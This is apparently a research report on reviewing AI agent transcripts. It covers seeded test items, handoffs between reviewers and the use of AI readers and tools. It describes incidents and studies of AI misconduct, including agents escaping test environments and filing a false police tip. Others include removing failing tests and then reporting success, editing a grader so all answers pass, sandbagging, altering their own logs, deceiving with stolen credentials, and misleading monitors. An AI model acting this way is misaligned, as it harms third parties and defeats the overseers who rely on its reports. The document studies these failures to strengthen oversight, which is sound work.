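Yu and colleagues suggest a second check whenever someone approves many changes in a row. That would work poorly for rare misconduct, because long runs of clear verdicts are then normal. If 1.7% of the transcripts in a queue are bad, a perfect reviewer would clear all of any given 100 transcripts about 18% of the time. The team needs transcripts with known answers to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

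### Distressing and tedious transcripts

Most coding and research transcripts are tedious but not upsetting. Other transcripts can contain the kind of material that content moderators see, such as descriptions of sexual abuse, threats, or conversations with someone who is suicidal. Reviewers are more likely to see this material when searching for misuse by users or testing whether a model will produce harmful content than when monitoring a company's coding agents.

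Distress needs separate attention because a reviewer can remain accurate while the work harms them. A team that checks only accuracy could overlook the harm.

Some precautions from content moderation are easy to adopt. A team can label a transcript's subject before a reviewer opens it, limit the hours anyone spends on disturbing material, let people decline it without penalty and offer counselling. Blurring works for images, but a reviewer usually has to read a passage to judge it. The software could instead hide passages irrelevant to the question, such as the text of an abusive story when the reviewer only needs to know whether the model refused to continue it.

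Rotating reviewers spreads exposure to distressing transcripts without reducing the total. If 200 such transcripts arrive each week, four reviewers would read 50 each, while 20 reviewers would read ten each. The larger group is better if harm increases steeply with exposure, but 16 more people see the material. Reading each transcript twice would double the total exposure, which is a good reason to reserve second readings of such material for uncertain or serious cases.

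### Testing reviewers with seeded transcripts

A seeded item is a transcript with a known answer that the team slips into a reviewer's queue. Airports use a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon or explosive to an X-ray image of a real bag. The system notifies screeners that the item was fictitious as soon as they detect it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

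A transcript team could run a seeding programme as follows.

1. Someone who doesn't review that queue collects confirmed cases from past reviews, along with harmless transcripts that look suspicious. The harmless ones measure false alarms.
2. The software inserts them at random points at a known average rate, such as one in 20, in the same format as everything else.
3. The reviewer, who knows that the programme exists but not which items are seeds, gives a verdict as usual.
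4. The software then reveals the answer, shows the step that mattered, and stops any escalation.
5. The team records the results separately, so that seeds don't inflate its count of real cases.

Suppose that a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded bad cases. Their estimated recall is 80%. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula for the interval is

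(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 20 seeds, the estimated range for the reviewer's catch rate is roughly 58% to 92%. The reviewer might be excellent or might be missing two cases in five, so 20 seeds are too few to rank reviewers. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At 27 minutes per transcript, 100 seeds would take each reviewer 45 hours, so most teams will have to collect results over several months or combine them across reviewers.

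Seeds may also help people notice rare targets. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. Adding 50 searches with feedback raised the share of Ts found in the ordinary searches, whether the extra searches came in one block or were scattered throughout. False alarms stayed very low.

The benefit depended on what the seeds looked like. In a second experiment, participants searched for both a T and an O. When every seed contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common seed. A fourth experiment suggested that seeds work by making targets seem more common, not just by giving feedback.

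Seeding transcripts only with edits to forbidden files may train reviewers to look for those edits without improving their detection of false reports. Seeds should cover the different behaviours the team cares about and vary in length, subtlety and where the problem occurs. If seeds are more obvious than real cases, the measured recall will be too high. If reviewers can recognise seeds by their style, the test measures only how well they recognise that style. Even good seeds can't measure how well reviewers detect a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before.

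Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging than those of Becker and colleagues. They compared double reading with a system in which one person read each image and spent the time saved on seeds, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the version with realistic tumour-like shapes, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Only seven pairs of initial readers took part in each version. In a search for serious misconduct, the extra detections may justify the extra false alarms.

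Becker and colleagues used seeds for one item in six in their experiment, and Chen and Howe used even more. Both rates are far higher than a transcript team could manage. At one in 20, seeds are probably more useful for measuring recall than for improving it.

Seeds could also test whether transcript reviewers get tired. A team would place them at random throughout the day and compare the share caught in the first and last hours. It would need about 135 seeds in each of those hours, or 270 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 65%. Ten reviewers could each read 27 of these seeds over a few months.

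### Breaks, rotation and workload

Until someone runs that test, it makes sense for reviewers to take a short break at least every hour. The break will often fall in the middle of a transcript, so before stopping, the reviewer should note where they are and what they still suspect.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, and between work with and without AI assistance, and watching for signs of fatigue, such as a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. A transcript team could track how often reviewers open the full tool results or the files an agent changed. But a reviewer may have good reasons to open fewer files, and one who stays active may not be paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI described continuing to prompt it and approve its actions without thinking about the content. One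 became more careful after discovering that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Learning that they had missed a seed might make transcript reviewers more careful too.

Random order prevents one type of transcript from always coming last. If the software sorts the queue by the monitor's score, reviewers reach the low-scoring transcripts when they are most tired, and the team may wrongly conclude that low scores are safe to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to put urgent cases first and shuffle the rest.

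Reviewers can find more misconduct when they are sent fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every escalation uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so safety is greatest when a system escalates only some of its cases. Suppose a monitor's 50 highest-scoring flags contain eight real cases and the next 150 contain two. A reviewer who reads only the first 50 and catches 85% of the real cases would find about seven. If reading all 200 lowered that rate to 60%, they would find six of the ten. These rates are invented, and a team would need seeded transcripts to measure its own.

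## What gets lost when a case passes from one reviewer to another?

In a handoff, one person or team passes an unfinished case, or responsibility for a queue, to another. A reviewer who takes over a case knows only what the previous reviewer wrote down or told them, whereas one returning from a break still remembers part of it. No study seems to have measured how much information is lost when transcript reviewers hand off cases. The best evidence on handoffs comes from hospitals, where a misunderstanding between shifts can injure a patient.

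### Where cases change hands

When a monitor passes a case to its first reviewer, the information lost is usually context. A flag may consist of a score and a step number, without the instruction that made the step a violation. Automatic blocking leaves the reviewer with even less information. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects actions such as an agent's attempt to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person sees an attempt with no result and cannot learn from the transcript what the agent would have done next. Blocking is justified to prevent damage, but it makes the case harder to judge.

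Uncertainty tends to get lost when the first reviewer sends a case to a specialist. To justify using an expert's time, the reviewer may describe the most alarming interpretation and leave out the innocent ones. The reviewer can also narrow the question. If they ask a security expert only whether a command was dangerous, the expert may answer correctly while neither of them checks whether the developer had approved the command.

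At the end of a shift, the thing most likely to be lost is a check that the reviewer meant to do but never wrote down. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of the night shift as a particularly critical moment in hospitals, because the night doctor takes over more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues. A company that wants a person to see severe alerts within 30 minutes, as OpenAI does, also needs night reviewers, and they may well face similar conditions.

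Reviewers who split a long transcript can lose the original instructions and also miss each other's faint suspicions. Someone reading steps 1 to 100 may see the agent save a password to a file and think little of it. The person reading steps 101 to 200 may then see a login that looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the file.

Outside auditors sometimes receive incomplete data, as METR did at first after the Hugging Face break-in. They also rarely know what is normal inside the company or how much its staff disagreed. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages and documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model found the draft largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model also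 reported that senior people had argued both for and against raising a risk rating. Anthropic published these comments, but an auditor who saw only the final rating would not have known about the disagreement.

Finally, a finding has to reach someone who can act on it, and what usually gets lost here is clear responsibility for responding. Reviewers can rarely stop an agent or withdraw its access themselves. If they post a warning in a shared channel, ten people may read it and each assume that someone else will respond. A less dramatic finding could easily wait much longer than an urgent one, which can move quickly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the same day it began reviewing their transcripts. In April, an outside tip led it to contractors who had gained unauthorised access to its models. It contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it,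 although the access had been open for weeks.

Small losses also add up. Suppose the first reviewer has a doubt about a case, and each transfer has an 80% chance of preserving it. If the case goes to a specialist, then a manager, then the team that runs the agent, the chance that the doubt reaches that team is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### Flags that nobody received

In two incidents at Anthropic that could be mistaken for handoff failures, the main failure happened before any reviewer had a case to hand over.

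A case can be lost before it reaches any reviewer, as happened during the eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' traffic, described earlier. According to Anthropic's risk report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so better notes between reviewers would not have helped. The Next Web reported that the gap came from a setting meant only for internal use. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its previous report, in February, which may help explain why nobody noticed.

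An empty queue looks the same whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. A team can tell the difference by regularly sending a harmless test item for each type of traffic and checking that it reaches a person. Testing only the filter would not have exposed this fault.

In Anthropic's later search of this traffic, Claude Sonnet 5 first flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests by contractors, leaving the 62 mentioned earlier. Besides those 62, staff read 30 of the deliberate tests, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse in them either.

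Much depended on the label "deliberate test", which doesn't rule out misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web adds that a testing role would have been enough. Reading a random 30 of the 378 was a sensible check, but by the rule of three, finding no misuse in them still allows for misuse in up to about a tenth of the total.

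### The false police tip

The other incident appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled it in, saying it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

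Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

If Novaknown's date is right, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so most of the delay was a failure of detection. Anthropic's response fits this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

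Only the last nine days could count as a slow handoff, and Anthropic may have spent them confirming the facts or looking for similar cases, since it was also preparing to notify other government agencies. If a team records when each case happened, when someone found it, and when the responsible person heard about it, it can see which delay needs fixing.

The police department's website also stopped the tip, marking it as spam and storing it without ever forwarding it to the police. This kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also meant that nobody at the department had a reason to ask where the tip had come from.

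### The I-PASS study

I-PASS is a structure for telling the next doctor about a patient. Its five parts translate fairly naturally to transcripts.

| Part | In a hospital | In transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How serious the suspected behaviour is |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far | What the agent had to do, and what it did |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Which checks remain |
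| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | What could change the verdict, and what to do then |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The next reviewer restates what is still open |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the program at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train paediatricians. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised for an hour with role-play and completed a computer module. Senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback. Every patient was supposed to get both a spoken and a written handoff in the new format.

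Each hospital collected data for six months before the change and for the same calendar months after it. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013. Nurses on the research team searched patients' records for possible errors five days a week, and collected incident reports and daily surveys from the junior doctors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

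| Rate per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that caused harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors that caused no harm | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Harm without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and the harm they caused fell by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. Healthier patients in the second period probably don't explain the improvement, because they would likely have lowered the rate of harm not caused by errors too, and that rate hardly changed.

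The results could still have other explanations. Every hospital adopted the programme, so there was no comparison group, although the staggered starts make it less likely that one outside event caused the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. The two doctors agreed only moderately on whether an incident was an error (kappa 0.47). Because the hospitals introduced everything at once, the study can't show whether the format, the training or the extra attention from senior doctors made the difference.

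The results also varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine but rose slightly at two others, even though written and spoken handoffs improved at every hospital. The two hospitals with by far the highest initial error rates account for about two-thirds of the overall reduction, so a hospital that starts with fewer errors might gain much less.

Later studies mostly measure whether handoffs contain the right information, which is easier to measure than harm. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine elements were still notably better than before, but hospital readmissions and urinary infections had not fallen significantly. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the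 Department of Medicine* describes a hospital in Sudan where the share of handoffs that mentioned how ill the patient was rose from 22% to more than two-thirds after training. These studies support the claim that a structure makes handoffs more complete, but the evidence that it prevents harm still depends heavily on the 2014 study.

Unlike a patient, a finished transcript doesn't change overnight, and the next reviewer can always reread it. A poor handoff should mainly waste time, provided the next reviewer does reread the transcript and doesn't rely on the summary. If the agent is still running, or its actions have left something exposed, the risks are closer to those of a hospital handoff, because the situation can get worse while the next reviewer catches up.

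### A handoff record for a transcript

The following case is invented. An agent had to upgrade a shop's customer database overnight, and the monitor flagged step 141 of 212. Priya has read part of the transcript and is about to go home, so she passes the case to Tomas.

| Field | Priya's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent send customer data outside the company? |
| Steps read | 1–20, 80–150 and 206–212 |
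| Steps not read | 21–79 and 151–205, plus the transcript of a second agent that this one started at step 97 |
| Evidence | **Step 1:** the developer asks for a backup in the approved storage. **Step 137:** the approved storage returns an error. **Step 139:** the agent writes that an address in some old notes should still belong to the company. **Step 141:** it uploads the backup to that address. **Step 142:** the upload succeeds. **Step 212:** it reports that the backup is in the approved storage. |
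| Rival explanations | A: the address is old company storage, and the agent was careless. B: someone else now controls the address, and the agent didn't check. C: the agent meant to send the data out. |
| Confidence | Almost certain that the upload happened. Fairly sure that the final report is false, unless the agent made another backup in steps 151–205. A is somewhat likelier than B, but only because of step 139. C seems unlikely. |
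| Next check | Ask the storage team who controls the address. Then read steps 151–205 and the second agent's transcript. |
| Owner | Tomas, who accepted the case at 17:50 |
| Deadline | 20:00 today for the address, because customer data may be exposed |

Without the form, Priya might have written: "Agent sent a backup to an old company address after the approved storage failed. Probably careless. Low severity." Each sentence is a reasonable guess, but together they would probably lead Tomas to close the case.

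The summary presents explanation A as fact, but Priya doesn't know that the address belongs to the company. Her only evidence is the agent's own reasoning, which, as earlier sections explained, is a weak basis for a finding. The summary also doesn't mention the second agent, or that she hasn't read 114 of the steps, more than half of the transcript. If explanation B is right, customers' details are on a stranger's server, and nobody has a deadline for checking.

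The unread steps could also contain evidence in the agent's favor. If it made a second backup in the approved storage at step 180, its final report would be true but incomplete. With Priya's record, Tomas knows where to look before he accuses the agent of lying.

### What the record costs

A record like this might take ten minutes to write. Suppose that it saves the next reviewer 30 minutes of rereading, and that *q* is the chance that the case changes hands. Writing the record saves time on average if

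30*q* > 10, or *q* > 1/3.

It therefore makes sense to write full records for cases that a reviewer escalates or leaves unfinished, and a line or two for the rest. Writing full records for 50 cases a week, about the number that reach people at Anthropic, would take more than eight hours. If 15 of those cases change hands, writing full records for only those would take two and a half hours. A full record may be worth writing for a severe case even when it saves no time, because a forgotten check could have serious consequences.

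Getting people to keep filling in the form is another problem. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Review software could help similarly by listing the steps a reviewer has opened and blocking the transfer of any case without an owner, but it could not confirm that the reviewer had read those steps carefully. Reviewers may also fill a long form with stock phrases, such as "medium confidence" in every record, so the form should have few, specific fields.

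### Anchoring the next reader

A good record can also bias the next reviewer, because people tend to stay close to the first judgement they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If Priya thought the address most likely belonged to the company, Tomas might look only for evidence that it does. In the earlier evidence on second readings, breast-screening readers who could see a colleague's decision sometimes copied it.

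How much the next reviewer should see depends on why they are getting the case. Tomas is continuing Priya's work, so he needs the whole record to avoid repeating her reading. If he later asks a specialist for an independent view on whether the agent meant to leak the data, the specialist should first see only the question, the transcript and the list of unread steps. Priya's explanations and confidence can stay hidden until the specialist has recorded a verdict. Even her list of evidence would draw the specialist's attention to steps 137 to 142, when the answer might be in step 60.

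A team could measure this effect with test transcripts in which the first reviewer's explanation is deliberately wrong. Half of the second readers would see the full record, and half would see only the factual fields. If those who saw the full record repeated the mistake much more often, the team should hide more of the record from second readers.

The last part of I-PASS is a safeguard that takes less work during an ordinary handoff. Before Priya leaves, Tomas writes one sentence about what is still unresolved. If he writes "confirm that the address is ours", she can see that he is already assuming her guess is right, and change the sentence to "find out who controls the address".

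## What changes when AI does most of the reading?

Tomas can check Priya's account by rereading the transcript. A person who takes over from an AI often can't check its account this way, because the AI may have read 1,000 transcripts while the person has time for ten. For the other 990, the person knows only what the AI passed on. How much information gets lost depends on the AI's job.

| AI's job | What people receive | What is left for people | Main risk |
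|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Full transcripts, most suspicious first | Every judgement, starting at the top | Nobody reaches a bad transcript with a low score |
| Summarising | A shorter account of each transcript | Interpreting the account and deciding when to open the original | The summary omits the step that mattered |
| Grouping | Clusters of similar transcripts or actions | Deciding whether each cluster is innocent | Misconduct that resembles ordinary work doesn't stand out |
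| Giving a verdict | A label, usually with a reason | Checking a sample and settling disputed cases | People accept wrong labels |

These jobs overlap in practice. If an AI ranks 1,000 transcripts and the team reads only the top 50, the team has in effect accepted a verdict of "harmless" for the other 950. A summary contains verdicts too, because the AI decides which steps to mention. If it summarised the billing run described earlier as "fixed a leap-year error after several attempts", it would leave out the change to the test file and the false report.

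### Tools for reviewing transcripts

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching large sets of transcripts. Its users build scanners, which can be simple word searches or questions that an AI model answers about each transcript. Dubois and colleagues use the library throughout their procedure, but they want people to read some raw transcripts before building any scanner, and warn that teams are often tempted to skip this step. At the exploratory stage, they use AI scanners to find transcripts that a person should read.

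They also suggest ways to keep a scanner from finding only what its builder expected. The first question can be broad, such as whether the transcript contains any errors. The labels can include "other", with space to explain, and the AI can state how confident it is. Several models can label the same transcript to show which cases are hard to classify. In the billing run, a scanner limited to "changed a forbidden file" and "harmless" could not record the false report.

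Transluce's tool Docent lets people open the full transcript behind an AI's finding. For its study of 8,600 coding sessions, Transluce published examples with links to the original transcripts. In one, a coding agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. Someone who read only the agent's closing message would have believed it. The study's AI judge also marked which of its verdicts were tough calls, so human reviewers can start with those.

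Hodoscope, mentioned earlier for exposing one model's shortcut on a coding test, groups actions for people to judge. It works in four steps.

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, and an AI model describes each action in general terms, without the details of the particular task.
2. Another model converts the descriptions into numbers, so that similar actions end up close together on a two-dimensional map.
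3. For each group of transcripts, such as all the runs of one model, the software colours the parts of the map where that group has more actions than the others.
4. A person clicks on points in the coloured areas, reads the original actions and decides whether they are a problem.

If *f* is one group's density at some spot on the map, and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the densities of the *k* other groups there, the colour depends on

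difference = *f* − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ) / *k*.

As a rough illustration, suppose 8% of one model's actions fall in a cluster, compared with 2%, 1% and 0% for three other models. The difference is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points, so the cluster stands out. If all four models took the same improper shortcut in 8% of their actions, the difference would be zero and the cluster would look ordinary.

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three coding benchmarks containing more than 63,000 actions. When they read actions in the order Hodoscope suggested, they reached the first confirmed problem after one to four actions on average. In random order, it took 6, 29 and 91 actions on the three benchmarks. Each discovery took less than ten minutes of human reading. Two of the three problems were already known, although the researchers rediscovered one of them under blind conditions.

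An AI verdict would have missed at least one of these problems. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the official answer in a project's history, and the model classified it as a routine step. It identified the problem only after reading a report that described the loophole. Zhong and colleagues contrast their tool with Docent and Inspect Scout, which they say require an investigator to already have a behaviour in mind. This slightly overstates the difference, since a broad scanner with an "other" category can also turn up surprises. But it makes sense to use grouping first to learn what to look for, then scanners to find every instance. When they added descriptions of the behaviour they had found to the instructions for AI monitors, the weaker monitors became more accurate.

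### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the fullest public account of people relying on AI readers. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

Working eight hours a day, they had 144 hours in total, or less than seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, without counting the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' shared board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full-time would need about 36 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

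The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public. An agent received a question and often divided the work among a large tree of other agents. The agents looked for patterns and brought back a small number of passages for people to inspect. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI supplied the credits for free. OpenAI also raised the agents' reading limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

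At first, the investigators often saved time by asking a question about only 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts of the 285 they then had. By the second visit, they could ask eight questions about every transcript. They also read some randomly chosen passages themselves and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR found it difficult to check the AI agents' work by hand because a message or a line of reasoning rarely made sense without a long stretch of the surrounding text. For example, the term "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and the investigators took it to mean a stage of one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name.

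The AI agents' own reports were the other obstacle. They came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. At three minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take 50 hours, more than a third of the investigators' time on site, not counting the time needed to check claims against the transcripts.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early version of a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that checking did not support, though it also found real examples of conflict between the agents. METR expects there are other errors it never caught. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered small parts of their own records, so an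 AI reader could summarise a passage accurately and still be wrong about what happened.

The team can catch an error like the one in the chart by counting. If a chart should cover 1,300 transcripts, they can ask how many went into it and where the rest are. Invented differences are harder to catch because someone has to open both sets and compare them.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. It also concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both judgements seem right. The investigators had to choose between an AI-assisted account with unknown errors and an account based on a tiny fraction of the evidence. METR sensibly concluded that it should be less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that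 people can investigate by hand.

Some of its findings also deserve more confidence than others. Whether an agent wrote a particular message is a factual question, and the investigators could check a sample of the answers, as they did in the message-tracing test described earlier. Judgments that the agents were reluctant, enthusiastic or deceptive depend much more on which passages an AI reader chose and how it described them.

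### Taking the agent's side

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, so METR considered the account substantially misleading. METR worries that its report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deception or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

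Sol was also one of the two main models in the incident. It produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set, so in those cases the reader and the subject were the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any.

Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most worrying of the company's cybersecurity incidents, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the model was in a simulation and harming nobody.

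People can make the same mistake. In its first report on these incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of an exercise. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing the task.

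In one experiment from that analysis, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results that the original had received, one at a time and without the preceding context. The fresh copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system. A review team could similarly have one AI reader judge only the instructions, actions and results, while another reads the whole transcript. If they disagree, the agent's explanation may have influenced the second reader, and a person should look. The team would still need the full review, because hiding the reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect in METR's earlier tests.

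AI readers can also overstate their findings. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training AI auditors to question another model and find out whether it has a hidden behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning the results looked, or simply on a hidden behaviour being present, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established.

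A different method worked better, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training used models with nothing to hide. The auditors then almost never raised false alarms in the tests. They were interviewing models rather than reading finished transcripts, but harmless examples probably matter for transcript readers too. A team that tests an AI reader only on bad transcripts can't tell whether it is perceptive or just flags everything.

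### How AI readers perform in tests

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests on the MALT transcripts with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 87% and 78% a year earlier, so detection had improved for reward hacking but hardly changed for sandbagging.

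Some cases were easy for the AI auditors. In one, an agent found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the library so that every answer would pass. Every AI auditor called this reward hacking, as the human reviewers had. AI readers also seem to have little trouble with messy writing. When METR (2025) rewrote reasoning traces to be shorter, vaguer or in a mix of languages, its monitors did about as well as on the originals.

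The more misconduct Hall and Thompson tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested are not feasible when a team must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second conclusion holds only if people also check a sample of the flags, for the reasons given earlier.

Two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect different instructions would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. Review software should count a refused transcript as unread. If it recorded the missing flag as a "clear" verdict, the transcripts with the most alarming content could go unread.

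Writing up an incident is harder than labelling one transcript. In a 2026 test, twelve models had ten minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to work out what had happened on an unauthorised message board that AI agents had set up on a German wiki, using the board's public logs. Human investigators had already written a report on the incident. An AI grader compared the models' reports with 38 findings from the human one and judged how well their summaries conveyed the main story.

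Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, about 52%, although in several runs it refused partway through and an older model took over. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 29% with ten minutes to 49% with two hours, but more time didn't help every model. GPT-6 Astra covered noticeably more findings when it was allowed a longer report, so its shorter reports had left out things it had found. METR similarly complained that its AI agents often failed to put the important findings first.

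OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. The same was true when the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic, so the results do not show loyalty to OpenAI. The scores should be read with some caution because the human report served as the answer key, so a model got no credit for noticing something the people had missed. The researchers had also seen the AI grader's scores when they checked its grading of individual findings.

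### People with AI help

A natural arrangement gives a human reviewer the AI's analysis and lets the person decide. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. A researcher carried out 10 AI safety projects honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. In 104 audits, 25 people tried to identify the sabotaged versions and what was wrong with them.

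Each person had up to 90 minutes of working time per project and received the final report, the code, a log of commands and file changes, and two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI tools and rerun the experiments. The AI auditors in the comparison received the same materials except the two audits, and could not run experiments.

The table shows two measures. The first is AUROC, the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one (guessing would give 0.50). The second is the average share of the 33 acts of sabotage that an auditor fully identified.

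| Auditor | AUROC | Sabotage fully identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. The AI auditors' lead could also be due to chance, since the study had only ten research questions and one saboteur. It is much clearer that every kind of auditor missed most of the sabotage. The records came from a human researcher and contained no AI reasoning traces, so agent transcripts might be easier to audit in some respects, though many would also be much longer.

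In one project, none of the five auditors noticed more than one of the three major acts of sabotage. Four fully identified the same one, and the fifth partly identified it. A reviewer who stops at the first clear violation can still give the right verdict on a transcript, but a team that wants to repair the damage has to keep reading.

People and AI also found different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two acts of sabotage that no person had identified even in part. One of these was correctly described in the Claude Opus 4.8 audits that the people had received, but nobody reported it.

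This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated answers too readily. Earlier sections described reviewers who seemed to copy automatic labels or a colleague's decisions. Reviewers can be too trusting in one setting and too dismissive in another because they have trouble telling which of the AI's statements are correct. Shenoy and colleagues had no group working without AI help, so they couldn't tell whether the ready-made audits helped, distracted or made no difference.

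Copying the AI's judgments can even make a reviewer look better to a manager who counts only confirmed cases. Suppose that an AI flags 90 transcripts, 40 bad and 50 harmless. A reviewer who judges each one independently, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would confirm 32 of the bad ones and two or three of the harmless ones. A reviewer who accepts half of the flags without checking, and judges the other half equally well, would confirm 36 bad ones and about 26 harmless ones. The second reviewer would find more misconduct in less time, but more than 40% of the confirmed cases would be false.

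### Checks on AI readers

The most direct way to keep reviewers from copying the AI's verdict is to have them record their own first. How to arrange this depends on what the AI does. If it ranks transcripts, the software can put the most suspicious ones in the queue without showing their scores. If it groups them, a reviewer can read several examples from a group and describe what they have in common before seeing the AI's name for it. If it gives a verdict, the software can hide that verdict until the reviewer has entered their own.

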